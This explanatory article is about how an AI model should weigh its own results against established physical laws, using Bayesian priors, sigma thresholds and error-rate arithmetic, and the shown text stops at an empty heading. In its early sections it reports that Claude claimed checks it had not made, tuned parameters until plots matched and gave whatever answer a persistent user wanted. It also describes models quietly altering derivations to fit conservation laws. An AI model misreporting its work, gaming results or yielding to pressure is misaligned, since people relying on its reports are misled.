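# How an AI model should behave when its own reasoning contradicts well-established physical laws

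## What it means for a model's reasoning to contradict a physical law

A physical law is a general statement about how nature behaves, such as conservation of energy, that physicists accept because a great many measurements agree with it. AI language models now carry out calculations, simulations and data analyses in physics, and they sometimes reach a result that such a law rules out. The cause is nearly always a mistake by the model. But physics has also advanced through results that at first looked like mistakes, so a model should not always assume the law is right. How it should behave depends on how secure the law is and how often the model's work is wrong.

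Suppose an engineer asks a model to compute the thrust of a sealed microwave cavity, a hollow copper cone with its tip cut off and both ends closed. A generator fills the cavity with microwaves, which bounce around inside and push on the walls. No gas or light leaves the cavity. The wide end has more area than the narrow end, so it seems that the microwaves should push the cavity toward the wide end. The model calculates the fields, adds up the forces and reports a net thrust of 2 millinewtons, roughly the weight of a fifth of a gram.

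This violates conservation of momentum. The total momentum (mass times velocity, for objects much slower than light, summed over all the parts) of an isolated system does not change. A rocket can speed up because its exhaust carries an equal amount of momentum backwards. A spacecraft with this cavity on board would speed up with nothing carrying momentum the other way.

### How a model arrives at such a result

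A language model produces text piece by piece, each piece depending on the text before it. Current models write out intermediate steps before they answer, so each step influences the ones that follow. A model that works as an agent also writes programs, runs them, reads the output and tries again when an attempt fails. The test instructions in *From Research Goals to Scientific Closure* (2026), for example, allow the agent to derive equations, write code, generate data and revise its approach, but not to ask anyone for guidance.

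In *Vibe physics*, Harvard physicist Matthew Schwartz described using only text prompts to steer the model Claude Opus 4.5 through a calculation in the theory of the strong nuclear force. The plan had 102 tasks in seven stages. Claude wrote a summary of each task, reread its summaries later, got an old Fortran simulation program running, and went through more than 110 drafts of the paper in two weeks.

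The first full draft took three days and looked professional. A later draft, which Schwartz had already corrected in many places, still had the wrong central formula. Claude had copied the formula from a different physical system without adapting it, and everything that followed depended on it. Schwartz needed hours to confirm that this was the problem. Claude had also reported checks that it had not made and adjusted parameters until the plots matched.

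A model's written steps may not be how it reached its answer. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 39 models on 75 problems in quantum field theory, the mathematical language of particle physics. On average, 7.2% of a model's correct answers came with a derivation that did not support them, though the strongest models were close to zero. In one case, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find how a certain number depends on a parameter λ. The expression it wrote equals 2 for every value of λ. It then mentioned "careful sign tracking" and gave the correct formula, which does depend on λ.

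Repeating a derivation does not necessarily correct it. In many of the failed runs that *PRL-Bench* (2026) examined, models repeatedly rederived the result and added unsupported assumptions to keep the argument looking consistent. However smoothly a derivation reads, it has been checked only if something outside it could have exposed an error, such as a second method, a special case with a known answer, or a conservation law.

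### Terms for weighing a result

The *prior* is the probability given to a claim before the new result is taken into account. The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the result is if the claim is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule connects them:

odds after the result = prior odds × likelihood ratio

As an illustration, if the prior odds that a law fails are one to a million, and a result is a hundred times more probable if the law fails than if it holds, the odds after seeing the result are one to ten thousand. A result that is equally probable whether or not the law holds leaves the odds unchanged, however striking it looks.

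*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. If a model is well calibrated, about nine in ten of the claims it makes with 90% confidence are true. An *artefact* is an apparent effect that comes from the instrument, the code or the analysis. For example, a simulation whose grid is too coarse can show a thrust that shrinks as the grid gets finer. An *anomaly* is a result that conflicts with accepted theory and has survived the first checks for error. The 2-millinewton result is not an anomaly yet, because nobody has checked it.

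### Four kinds of contradiction

A model's result can conflict with a law in four ways. Only conflicts between two accepted theories and conflicts between a law and data can reveal anything new about nature.

A model's derivation can contradict a theorem of the same theory it started from, as in the cavity calculation. The model began with Maxwell's equations, which govern electric and magnetic fields. Together with the mechanics of the matter in the walls, those equations imply conservation of momentum. The science-fiction writer Greg Egan made this point about a real proposal for such a thruster in *Resonant Modes of a Conical Cavity*, and also calculated the forces. In his example, the end caps lie 2.5 and 10 centimetres from the point where the cone would have ended, and the side wall slopes at 20 degrees to the axis. The microwaves push harder on the wide end, but they also press on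 the sloping side wall, and that force points towards the narrow end. The net force on the caps and the force on the side wall are equal and opposite, each between 9.3 and 9.8 newtons per joule of stored energy. If the cavity holds 10 millijoules, an error of about 2% in either force produces a spurious thrust of 2 millinewtons.

Either the model has made a mistake or the cavity does not meet the theorem's assumptions. The theorem applies to an isolated system. If microwaves leak out of one end, they carry momentum away and can produce thrust without violating the theorem, but a beam must carry about 600 kilowatts to produce 2 millinewtons of thrust.

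An unmet assumption can sometimes lead to a discovery. Gluons are the particles that carry the strong force, and physicists compute the probability of a collision's outcome from a quantity called an amplitude. They had generally presumed that a certain class of gluon amplitudes was zero. The usual argument for this assumes that the particles' momenta have no special alignment. Anthropic (2026) recounted how OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro took expressions that physicists had worked out by hand for small numbers of gluons, simplified them and guessed a general formula. Another version of the model derived and proved the formula in about 12 hours, and it passed the standard consistency checks. The amplitudes are not zero when the momenta line up in a particular way. This discovery shows where the usual argument stops applying, but it doesn't change the theory of gluons.

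A contradiction of this kind cannot count against the law itself, because what Maxwell's equations imply does not depend on whether nature obeys them. A model that makes an error in the end-cap integral would make it just as often in a universe where sealed cavities did accelerate. Its result of 2 millinewtons is therefore equally probable whether or not the law holds, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1. Even if the derivation and the theorem it contradicts were both flawless, they would show only that the theory's assumptions contradict one another, which is a fact about mathematics.

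A model can reason without error and still reach a contradiction when two accepted theories conflict. One example is the question of what happens to the information in a book that falls into a black hole. According to quantum theory, the final state of an isolated system always determines its initial state, so the information must survive. Stephen Hawking's 1970s calculation, which combines quantum fields with Einstein's theory of gravity, predicts that the black hole evaporates into radiation that carries no information about the book. Both theories have passed demanding experiments, so the contradiction shows that one of them, or the way of combining them, must fail under conditions that nobody has measured.

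When a model's reasoning contradicts a physical law, at least one of them is wrong, but there may be no way to tell which. According to Huxiu's *数学刚被AI“攻陷”，物理学家会是下一批吗？* (2026), an article on AI in theoretical physics, AI can produce consistent theories of quantum gravity that nobody can test, because observing the effects would take machines far beyond present technology.

A model might analyse readings from a real cavity on a sensitive balance and find a thrust of 2 millinewtons. The readings could have come out differently, and they are more probable if the thrust exists than if it does not, so the likelihood ratio is above 1. The more easily the set-up can produce a false thrust, the closer the ratio is to 1. Egan lists air currents from the warm cavity and electromagnetic forces between the device and the equipment around it as possible sources. Some laboratories reported small thrusts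 for real cavities of this type, known as EmDrives, and these did turn out to be artefacts.

The contradiction can start with a user's theory. A user might tell the model that the cavity pushes against "the quantum vacuum" and ask for help with the equations. The model objects, the user insists, and twenty messages later the model is writing that conservation of momentum needs a correction term. *Microdosing Vibe Physics* (2025), a post on the physics blog 4gravitons, described people who claimed to do theoretical physics by chatting with an AI. The most prominent were technology entrepreneurs, and the blogger, a physicist, had not seen one who understood physics. Expertise does not fully protect against this problem. Schwartz found that if he pressed Claude on a point for long enough, it would give the answer he seemed to want, whether or not it was justified.

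A model that yields to pressure will agree with false theories about as readily as with true ones, so its agreement is almost no evidence that a theory is true (the likelihood ratio is close to 1). Any merit in the user's theory lies in a derivation or in data, which people can judge without the conversation.

### Two ways to get it wrong

The *crank failure* is to treat an error as a discovery and defend it against correction. For example, a model might claim that sealed cavities can accelerate themselves, and answer each objection with a new mechanism. The *conformist failure* is to drop, alter or ignore a sound result because it conflicts with accepted theory.

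A model may also have a habit of altering its derivation to fit a physical law, which is easy to miss because the answer is often right. Suppose the model calculates a thrust of 2 millinewtons, has learned that the total must be zero, and changes a factor in one integral until the forces cancel. It now reports the correct thrust from a worthless derivation. If it adjusted readings from the thrust balance in the same way, it would delete a real effect.

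Both tendencies appear in current work. Lu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Can Theoretical Physics Research Benefit from Language Agents?*, warn that models may produce solutions that are mathematically plausible but break conservation laws. *Axiomatic World Modeling for Physics Reasoning* (2026) describes almost the reverse: models add an assumption without saying so, typically a conservation law that the problem did not supply, and then reason coherently about the wrong problem. Liu and colleagues report a small example of this conformist failure. The model Kimi K3 derived the correct expression for a conserved charge, but its final answer multiplied that expression by a constant to match the conventional definition, even though the problem had specified a different one.

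Making a model less likely to defend its mistakes can also make it more likely to abandon correct work. Kagan-Kans (2026), in *I spoke to seven physics experts grappling with the AI revolution*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at first seemed to solve nearly 90% of *TheoPhysEval* (2026), a set of 50 research problems in theoretical physics with unpublished solutions. The organisers showed Astra the human solutions to the rest and asked where it had gone wrong. Astra replied that the humans had made the mistakes, and it was right. Its true score was 49 out of 50. A more deferential model would have withdrawn correct work, though a contributor's solution is much weaker evidence than a law of physics. But if developers reward a model for standing its ground, it will also defend wrong formulas like the one in Schwartz's draft.

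Unless a model gets better at telling sound derivations from faulty ones, changing how much it trusts itself only trades one kind of error for another. It will either accept more faulty derivations or reject more sound ones. Better checking can reduce both errors, and physics is well suited to checking because it is often much easier to test whether a finished derivation respects a conservation law than to produce the derivation.

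### Why this matters in practice

Physicists now leave models to work alone for long stretches. Correct answers in the TheoPhysEval test each followed a single human prompt and cost less than $3 on average. Kagan-Kans reports that Andreas Karch, a physicist at the University of Texas at Austin, keeps AI agents running 24 hours a day. Human checking is slower. Latent Space, a publication about AI engineering, described new results in quantum gravity that took less than three days to generate with ChatGPT and another three weeks to verify.

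The near-perfect scores come from problems with a well-defined answer, and open-ended research is harder. *Is Physics Dead?* (Sous, 2026) reported that faulty questions explain many low scores on older physics tests. For *FrontierPhysics* (You, Ke and colleagues, 2026), however, physicists built and reviewed 56 tasks from their own research projects, and the best of 26 configurations still passed only 46 of its 168 runs. You, Ke and colleagues reviewed the runs by hand and found that the leading agents' main weaknesses were insufficiently rigorous reasoning and limited expert intuition, while gaps in knowledge of physics mattered less.

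In a long project, later results depend on earlier ones. If the 2 millinewtons appear in task 12 of 102 and nobody checks them, they may be used in a satellite's fuel budget by task 60. Software agents often catch such errors because they can run tests. In *Physics Is All You Need?*, Nguyen (2026) supervised an AI agent that was building a scientific program and recorded 15 problems. The agent solved ten of them by itself by comparing its output with reference results. New theoretical work usually has no reference results, and Hugging Face, in its *physics-intern* project to build an autonomous physics agent, cites the lack of a reliable feedback signal as the reason the field is hard for such agents. Conservation laws are among the few checks that remain, and an agent can't use them as checks if it treats every violation as a discovery or edits violations out of its work.

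## How firmly different physical laws are established

A conservation law works as a check only if physicists are right to trust it, and they use the word "law" for statements of very different reliability. No experiment has ever found a violation of conservation of momentum, so a model that contradicts it has almost certainly made a mistake. Ohm's law, by which the current through a wire is proportional to the voltage, fails in every light-bulb filament as it heats up. A model whose data contradict Ohm's law may therefore have learned something about the material.

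### What the prior should depend on

A prior probability applies to a specific claim, such as that a law fails by one part in a thousand in a particular apparatus. Physicists expect general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, to fail somewhere because it conflicts with quantum theory, but that is no reason to think it fails for a falling brick.

The precision of past tests matters because it limits how large a violation can be. If experiments confirm a law to one part in a trillion, they have already ruled out a violation of one part in a million under the same conditions. Variety matters too, since a hundred repetitions of one experiment can all contain the same fault. Such a *shared error* makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems. Tests that use an atomic clock, a particle collider and a telescope are unlikely to share an error.

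The prior for a violation should also be lower if much other physics relies on the law. A failure of momentum conservation ought to have shown up in rocket flights and particle tracks, and anyone who claims one has to explain why it did not. Finally, the case may lie outside the law's *tested domain*, the range of conditions (energies, distances, speeds, materials) in which experiments have checked it. Outside that range the law is an extrapolation, even if it is a good one.

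### Conservation laws

Conservation of energy, momentum and electric charge are among the most secure laws in physics, partly because of a theorem that the mathematician Emmy Noether published in 1918. A symmetry is a change that leaves the laws of a system as they were. Noether proved that every continuous symmetry comes with a quantity that stays constant. If the laws are the same tomorrow as today, that quantity is energy. If they are the same in Paris as in Tokyo, it is momentum. For energy, the theorem takes one line:

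dE/dt = −∂L/∂t

Here E is the energy and L is the Lagrangian, a function (usually kinetic minus potential energy) from which the equations of motion follow. The right-hand side is zero, and E stays constant, unless L changes with time apart from any motion of the system's parts.

A conservation law also implies a symmetry, as *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* (Pitts, 2019) emphasises. The inference in either direction assumes that nothing outside acts on the system and that its equations come from a Lagrangian. So if a sealed microwave cavity really accelerated, either the laws governing it would differ from place to place or something outside would be pushing it. Whenever laboratories in two cities get the same result, they also crudely test the symmetry behind momentum conservation.

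How firmly a conservation law is established depends on its theoretical support as well as on how precisely it has been tested. A 2015 search at the Borexino detector in Italy found no electrons decaying into a neutrino and light, which would violate conservation of charge. The result put the electron's lifetime for that decay above 6.6 × 10²⁸ years. Data from the Super-Kamiokande detector in Japan put the proton's lifetime for one type of decay above 10³⁴ years. That decay would violate conservation of baryon number (roughly, the number of protons and neutrons). Although the proton limit is much longer, many theorists expect protons to decay eventually, and hardly any expect electrons to. Charge conservation follows from a symmetry that underlies the theory of electromagnetism, while conservation of baryon number has no comparable support. Physicists also once assumed that the mirror image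 of any physical process could occur, until experiments on radioactive decay in the 1950s showed otherwise.

Even energy conservation is open to question. Pitts quotes the philosopher Jeremy Butterfield, who calls it "not sacrosanct" because physicists doubted it twice in the early years of quantum theory and one current proposal for explaining quantum measurement violates it slightly. Pitts adds that a small violation would not be a catastrophe for physics. A violation too small for past experiments to have detected should therefore have a far higher prior than one that would move a spacecraft.

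In cosmology, an AI model may correctly calculate that light loses energy as the universe expands and that no matter gains this energy. This result is consistent with general relativity. On the usual view, the theory has only a balance equation for the energy of matter and radiation, and the energy of gravity has no definite location. Pitts defends a minority view in which general relativity has infinitely many conserved energies. The calculation is correct on either view, so a model that changed it to keep the light's energy constant would introduce an error.

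### The second law of thermodynamics

According to the second law, the entropy of an isolated system does not decrease. Entropy measures how many microscopic arrangements are compatible with what one can see of the system. The law is statistical: decreases are possible, but processes that lower entropy by an amount ΔS are rarer than processes that raise it by the same amount, by a factor of about

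e^(−ΔS/k)

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. If ΔS is 5k, the factor is about 1 in 150, and physicists have watched such reversals happen to microscopic beads in water. But suppose a billionth of a joule of heat passes unaided from an object at 17 °C to one at 27 °C. Entropy falls by about 8 billion k, and the odds against it are a number with more than 3.6 billion digits.

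A simulation of twenty molecules should occasionally show entropy falling, and one in which it never fell would be suspicious. But a simulated engine that runs indefinitely on the heat of the sea contains a bug.

### Relativity and falling bodies

Lorentz invariance, the principle behind special relativity, means that the laws of physics are the same in a laboratory pointing in any direction and moving at any constant velocity. Theorists have catalogued the ways this could fail and given each one a coefficient, which is zero if the principle is exact. Experimenters then look for signs of a nonzero coefficient, such as an atomic frequency that shifts as the Earth turns.

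Some of these tests are far stricter than others. *Complete-Coverage Searches for Lorentz Violation in the Minimal Matter Sector* (2025) lists an upper limit of about 10⁻³³ for one neutron coefficient and about 10⁻¹² for another, which is 10²¹ times looser. These coefficients belong to the simplest part of the catalogue. *Nonminimal Lorentz Violation in Atomic and Molecular Spectroscopy Experiments* (2026) covers more complicated ones and reports that experiments have constrained only about 25% of those for electrons, protons and neutrons, and 16% of those for muons, the electron's heavier relatives.

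Physicists also have theoretical reasons to keep looking for violations. *Probing Beyond the Standard Model Scenarios in Long-baseline and Astrophysical Neutrino Experiments* (2025) notes that some models in string theory and loop quantum gravity allow them at the Planck scale, an energy of about 10²⁸ electronvolts. (An electronvolt is the energy an electron gains when accelerated through one volt.) The effect in those models is tiny at low energies, so they don't support an AI model's derivation of a spaceship travelling faster than light.

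The equivalence principle, the starting point of general relativity, implies that all bodies fall at the same rate if only gravity acts on them. The French satellite MICROSCOPE tested this between 2016 and 2018 with two nested hollow cylinders, one of titanium alloy and the other of platinum alloy. Electrostatic forces held the cylinders in place as they fell around the Earth, so any difference in how they fell would have shown up as a difference in the forces needed. *MICROSCOPE mission* (Touboul, Métris et al., 2022) reported a fractional difference of −1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵, with a statistical uncertainty of 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁵ and a systematic uncertainty of 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁵. This result is consistent with zero and about two million times more precise than the limit set by Loránd Eötvös and colleagues in the early twentieth century.

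The analysis also shows how to remove glitches from data without removing a real violation. The satellite's insulation probably crackled, causing glitches that could mimic a violation. Touboul and colleagues removed them, then added artificial violations to the data and confirmed that their method still measured these correctly. A second instrument held two platinum cylinders, which should fall identically even if the principle fails, and it measured no difference between them.

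### Gravity at short distances

Under Newton's law, the gravitational force between two bodies falls with the square of the distance between them. Astronomers have tested this very precisely over planetary distances, but *Short-Range Tests of the Gravitational Inverse-Square Law* (Murata, Fujiie and Suzuki, 2026) describes the precision below laboratory scale as poor. Even Newton's constant G, which physicists measure with bodies roughly ten centimetres apart, is known to only about one part in 100,000.

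Experimenters usually describe a possible deviation by adding a term to the potential energy:

V(r) = V_N(r) × [1 + α e^(−r/λ)]

A possible departure from Newton's law of gravity can be described as an extra force with strength α relative to gravity and range λ, the distance over which it fades away. In 2020 a University of Washington group measured forces at separations down to 52 micrometres, about the width of a hair, and excluded an extra force as strong as gravity (α = 1) with a range above about 39 micrometres.

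A force at that limit would make the attraction between two small masses about 60% stronger at 52 micrometres, but at one millimetre it would add only two parts in ten billion. Confirming the law at one distance can therefore provide almost no evidence about another. There is also a known way the law could fail, because it depends on space having three dimensions. Murata and colleagues explain that *n* small extra dimensions would make the potential vary as 1/r^(1+n) at distances shorter than their size. If a model derives a deviation at 10 micrometres from such a theory, it has contradicted no measurement, but a deviation of 60% at one metre would contradict a great many.

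### Rules for particular materials

Hooke's law for springs, Ohm's law and the Wiedemann–Franz law are useful summaries of how many materials behave. Under the Wiedemann–Franz law, the ratio of a metal's thermal to electrical conductivity is proportional to temperature. In 2017 experimenters found that, near the temperature at which vanadium dioxide turns into a metal, its electrons carry about a tenth of the heat that the law predicts, but this did not require changing any deeper law.

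Exceptions like this are common because the rules depend on assumptions about how electrons or atoms move, and a new material may not satisfy them. A model should still check for a bad contact or a wrong unit first, but it needs only ordinary evidence to conclude that such a rule has failed.

### Carroll's argument about everyday physics

The physicist Sean Carroll has argued that physicists already know all the laws underlying everyday life. In *The Quantum Field Theory on Which the Everyday World Supervenes* (2021) the argument runs roughly as follows:

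1. At everyday energies, an *effective field theory* describes nature. This is a quantum field theory meant to be accurate only up to some energy.
2. Such a theory specifies the range in which it applies. Within that range, unknown physics at higher energies can alter the values of the theory's constants, but its other effects are too small to matter.
3. The "Core Theory" (the Standard Model of particle physics plus general relativity) is such a theory, and experiments have tested it up to about 10¹¹ eV.
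4. Everyday processes involve energies below about 10⁹ eV.
5. A new particle or force that affected everyday matter noticeably would have to interact with known particles strongly enough for experiments to have found it, and they have not.
6. So no unknown particle or force matters in everyday life.

Physicists cannot predict everything these laws imply, and Carroll does not claim they can. Nobody can compute a cell's behavior from the Standard Model, and new superconductors will still surprise people.

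Some philosophers doubt the framework in the first two premises. *Naturalness, Wilsonian Renormalization, and "Fundamental Parameters" in Quantum Field Theory* (2018) discusses Laura Ruetsche's suggestion that the possible theories at high energies may extend beyond quantum field theory. If so, a guarantee derived within quantum field theory might not cover them. Adlam (2024), in *Quantum Field Theory and the Limits of Reductionism*, questions the assumption that what happens at small scales determines everything at large ones, but does not claim to have refuted it. If the assumption is wrong, physicists may not be able to infer how 10²³ particles behave together from collisions between a few. *Strong emergence in condensed matter physics* (2019) objects that the supposedly fundamental laws are not exact. Quantum theory still uses one rule for how a system evolves and another for what a measurement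 finds, and physicists disagree about how the two fit together.

Carroll wrote that immaterial souls acting on matter would "overthrow everything we think we have learned about modern physics". Pitts criticises this rhetoric because much of modern physics would survive, such as the theorem linking a particle's spin to its quantum statistics. His correction is fair, and with other supposed violations, too, one has to work out which results would be disturbed.

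The short-range gravity experiments leave room for undiscovered forces, but these don't undermine the fifth premise because they would be too weak to matter in everyday life, though they could affect a very sensitive experiment. Gravity is so weak that a force a million times stronger would still be about 10³⁰ times weaker than the electrical repulsion between two protons.

The objections give more reason to think that Carroll's list of laws might be incomplete than to expect any particular violation. Each microwave photon in the sealed cavity carries about 10⁻⁵ eV, sixteen orders of magnitude below the highest energies in the third premise. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a 10% chance that one of the premises is false. Even then, the error would have to allow a thrust in this cavity while leaving radar sets and microwave ovens working normally. If the chance of that is one in a hundred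 million, the prior for a real thrust is one in a billion.

### The argument from overthrown theories

Physicists were once confident that light waves traveled through a substance called the ether and that heat was a fluid called caloric. The *pessimistic induction* is the argument that, since so many successful theories turned out to be false, today's probably will too. Parisian intellectuals were already making a version of it in the 1890s, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*. The best-known modern version comes from the philosopher Larry Laudan, who listed a dozen abandoned theories and posits in 1981.

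Laudan chose the examples, so they can't show how often theories fail. For *The History of Science as a Graveyard of Theories*, Mizrahi randomly sampled 40 "posits" (things that theories assume to exist) from two scientific dictionaries and a companion to the history of science. Scientists still accept 32 of them, debate five, and have abandoned three: the ether, absolute space and epigenesis. This 7.5% failure rate is probably too low, because reference books cover current ideas more fully than abandoned ones. Mizrahi also cites Ludwig Fahrbach's finding that scientists abandoned every theory on Laudan's list more than a century ago, when they had done only about 5% of all scientific work to date.

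A model checking a calculation mainly needs to know whether a theory's predictions still hold after the theory is replaced. The mathematician Henri Poincaré pointed out in 1900 that Augustin Fresnel's equations for the reflection of light had survived the change from an ether theory to Maxwell's electromagnetic theory. Physicists kept the equations but changed their account of what was vibrating. This illustrates the limiting-case reply, which holds that the old theory remains accurate under the conditions in which people had tested it. Laudan's *A Confutation of Convergent Realism* attacked the broader claim that new theories generally preserve the relations and entities of the old ones. The abandonment of the ether supports Laudan on entities, but a model can still use Fresnel's equations to calculate how much light a window reflects without assuming that the ether exists.

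Physicists can sometimes calculate how wrong the old law is. *Reflections on the four facets of symmetry* (2011) gives the example of Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's orbital period to the size of its orbit and ignores the planet's mass. The error is roughly the planet's mass divided by the Sun's, or one part in a thousand for Jupiter. For a satellite moving at 7.7 kilometres per second, special relativity corrects Newton's mechanics by less than one part in a billion.

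*Empirical structure physicalism and realism, Hempel's dilemma, and an optimistic meta-induction* (2025) gives a reason to expect this to continue: physicists are very unlikely to replace a theory with one that fits the observations less well. A successor to general relativity will have to reproduce the MICROSCOPE result. The history of science is therefore a good reason to raise the prior for failures outside the tested domain. There is probably a well over 50% chance that physicists will one day replace general relativity with a deeper theory, but a negligible chance that the replacement will change the predicted fall of a brick by 1%.

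### Putting numbers on the prior

The prior probability that a law fails should not be zero, however secure the law is. The statistician Dennis Lindley called this *Cromwell's rule*, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 begged the Church of Scotland to "think it possible that you may be mistaken". Under Bayes' rule, prior odds of zero stay at zero whatever the likelihood ratio. Lindley suggested leaving a one-in-a-million chance that the moon is made of green cheese, since otherwise even an army of astronauts returning with samples could not change one's mind. A model with a prior of zero for a real thrust would have to dismiss every possible measurement of one, so it would commit the conformist failure whenever the thrust was real.

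Lindley's rule against assigning probabilities of 0 or 1 makes an exception for statements of logic, such as 2 + 2 = 4. A model should still leave some room for error when it relies on the theorem that a sealed cavity obeying Maxwell's equations has no net thrust, because it can misremember the theorem or apply it to a cavity with a leak.

The priors below are rough judgements, and a physicist could reasonably change any of them by a factor of ten or more. None is lower than one in a billion because, even as measurements get more precise, there is always some chance that physicists have misunderstood what they measured.

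| Claim | Main evidence | Rough prior |
|---|---|---|
| A sealed laboratory device gains momentum or energy from nothing | No confirmed case; symmetry of the laws; Carroll's argument | 1 in a billion |
| A machine keeps moving heat from cold to hot without using energy | Statistics of huge numbers of molecules | 1 in a billion |
| Titanium and platinum fall at rates that differ by one part in a trillion | Touboul and colleagues' limit, hundreds of times stricter | 1 in 100 million |
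| Gravity deviates measurably from Newton's law at 10 micrometres | Weak limits; some theories predict it | 1 in 1,000 |
| A standard rule for metals fails in a newly made compound | Many known exceptions | 1 in 20 |

### Extraordinary claims

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the maxim that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, and David Hume and Pierre-Simon Laplace had said much the same long before. By Bayes' rule, a claim with a lower prior needs a larger likelihood ratio to reach the same final odds.

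Carl Sagan's maxim was that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence, but he never said how much evidence counts as extraordinary. The geologist David Deming argued that people can therefore use the maxim to suppress innovation and protect orthodoxy. The psychologist Etzel Cardeña added that many discoveries that transformed a science seemed extraordinary at first, and might not have been accepted if scientists had insisted on extraordinary evidence.

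This criticism is right about how people often use the maxim. A claim is not extraordinary merely because most experts dislike it, though a model trained on their writing could easily confuse the two. Anyone who calls a claim extraordinary should be able to name the measurements it conflicts with. This is easy for a claim that a sealed cavity produces thrust, but there may be no such measurements for a claim of odd conductivity in a new compound. It also matters whether one is deciding what to believe or what to investigate, since a claim with a prior of one in a thousand is probably false but can still be worth a week of somebody's time.

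Particle physicists usually require an effect of at least 5 *sigma* before they claim a discovery. Sigma measures the size of an effect relative to the typical size of random fluctuations. Background fluctuations alone would produce an effect of 5 sigma or more about three times in ten million. *Statistics for Searches at the LHC* (2013) questions whether one threshold suits every case, and suggests that it is natural to require more than 5 sigma if only a fifth force or faster-than-light neutrinos could explain a result.

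Lyons (2013), in *Discovering the Significance of 5 sigma*, proposed a graded scale. Besides surprise, it takes into account the impact of a discovery, the risk of systematic errors (faults in the apparatus or analysis that do not average out), and the *look-elsewhere effect*: the more places one searches, the more likely a fluke is to turn up in one of them. These are eight of the fourteen searches that Lyons rated:

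| Search | Surprise | Look-elsewhere effect | Systematic errors | Sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top quarks produced singly | No | No | No | 3 |
| Neutrinos changing type | Medium | Two unknown quantities | No | 4 |
| Deviation in the muon's magnetism | Yes | No | Yes | 4 |
| Higgs boson | Medium | Unknown mass | Medium | 5 |
| Fourth family of particles | Yes | Unknown mass and decay | No | 6 |
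| Supersymmetric particles | Yes | Very large | Yes | 7 |
| Gravitational waves | No | Enormous | Yes | 7 |
| Neutrinos faster than light | Enormous | No | Yes | More than 8 |

The chance of a random fluctuation of at least 3 sigma is about 1 in 740, while at 8 sigma it is below one in a thousand trillion. Lyons offered these thresholds to provoke discussion, and they depend on more than how surprising a discovery would be. Physicists expected gravitational waves to exist, but a search for them covers so many times, frequencies and signal shapes that flukes are a serious risk.

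A result can lie more than 5 sigma from a theory's prediction and still have a likelihood ratio that favors that theory over a rival. In an example from Lyons, the accepted theory predicts 10 events, a rival predicts 100, and the experiment finds 31. This is more than 5 sigma above the accepted theory's prediction, but it is about a hundred million times more probable under that theory than under the rival. A model that reports "5 sigma evidence against the law" should therefore also check how well the alternative fits.

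A sigma value is only as reliable as the error estimate behind it. Lyons calculates that if systematic errors dominate and are twice as large as the experimenters thought, a 5 sigma result is only 2.5 sigma and about 20,000 times more likely to occur by chance. Lyons admits to suspecting an undiscovered fault when neutrinos seem to travel faster than light. Physicists reported such a result in 2011 at about 6 sigma, and a badly connected cable turned out to be a main cause.

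## How much a model's own derivation should count against a law

Faulty equipment caused the error in the neutrino experiment. When an AI model reports that a law has failed, the most likely cause is a mistake in the model's own work. The more likely such a mistake is, the less the report can count against the law.

### How errors limit the evidence

A model that derives a thrust from Maxwell's equations alone has no evidence against conservation of momentum, because it would make the same mistake in any universe. So suppose that it has analysed readings from a thrust balance and concludes that the sealed cavity accelerates itself. Let V stand for "the violation is real" and R for "the model reports a violation". Bayes' rule gives

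P(V | R) / P(not V | R) = [P(V) / P(not V)] × [P(R | V) / P(R | not V)]

where the vertical bar means "given" and the last factor is the likelihood ratio.

If the law holds and the balance works properly, the model can report a violation only by making a mistake. Let *e* be its *error rate*, the probability that the analysis contains a mistake nobody has noticed. Let *m* be the probability that such a mistake looks like this violation. Then

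P(R | not V) = e × m

and since P(R | V) cannot exceed 1,

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (e × m)

A longer or more elegant derivation is stronger evidence only if it makes e or m smaller. For the model's report to make the violation more likely than not, e × m, the probability that the model produces this false result, must be smaller than the prior odds of the violation. If the prior is one in a billion, the model would have to produce this false result in fewer than one in a billion analyses.

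Suppose, for illustration, that the prior probability of a real thrust is one in a million, which is a thousand times higher than the rough prior given earlier for such devices. If the thrust is real, the model reports it with probability 0.9. If there is no thrust, the model makes an error with probability 0.1, and one error in ten looks like a thrust, so it reports a false thrust with probability 0.01. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9 / 0.01 = 90, which raises the probability of a real thrust to about 9 in 100,000.

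If only one of a million devices works, the model will report thrust from about 10,000 that produce none, and it has a 90% chance of detecting the one that works. Any given report of thrust is therefore almost certainly wrong, even though the model is right about 99% of the devices.

Further checks can change this. Suppose the result passes four more independent checks, each of which a right result always passes and a wrong result passes one time in ten. Each check multiplies the odds by ten, so the combined ratio is 900,000 and the probability of a real thrust is about 47%.

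Whether the checks are independent matters a great deal. Suppose there is a probability of 0.001 that a single mistake, such as a wrong calibration constant used in all five analyses, produces the false thrust and survives every check. The ratio then cannot exceed 0.9 / 0.001 = 900, and the probability of a real thrust stays below 0.1%. A hundred more checks that rely on the same constant would not raise either limit.

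The table applies the same three ratios to other priors.

| Prior for the violation | After the first result (ratio 90) | After four independent checks (ratio 900,000) | Ceiling with the shared error (ratio 900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion (sealed device) | 9 in 100 million | 0.09% | 9 in 10 million |
| 1 in a million (illustration) | 9 in 100,000 | 47% | 0.09% |
| 1 in 1,000 (gravity at 10 micrometres) | 8% | 99.9% | 47% |
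| 1 in 20 (rule for metals, new compound) | 83% | Over 99.9% | 98% |

One analysis is enough to make it probable that a rule for metals fails, but an equally good analysis makes a self-accelerating cavity hardly more believable than before.

The same arithmetic applies to a model that proposes many new ideas. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) call a model's plausible but unsettled claims its frontier. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that the ratio of discoveries to falsehoods in the frontier is γ / (1 − γ), where γ is the average probability that a frontier claim is true. If γ is one half, the model produces one falsehood per discovery. If γ is one in a thousand, the model produces 999 falsehoods per discovery, and something other than the model has to separate the true claims from the false ones.

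### Price's lottery objection

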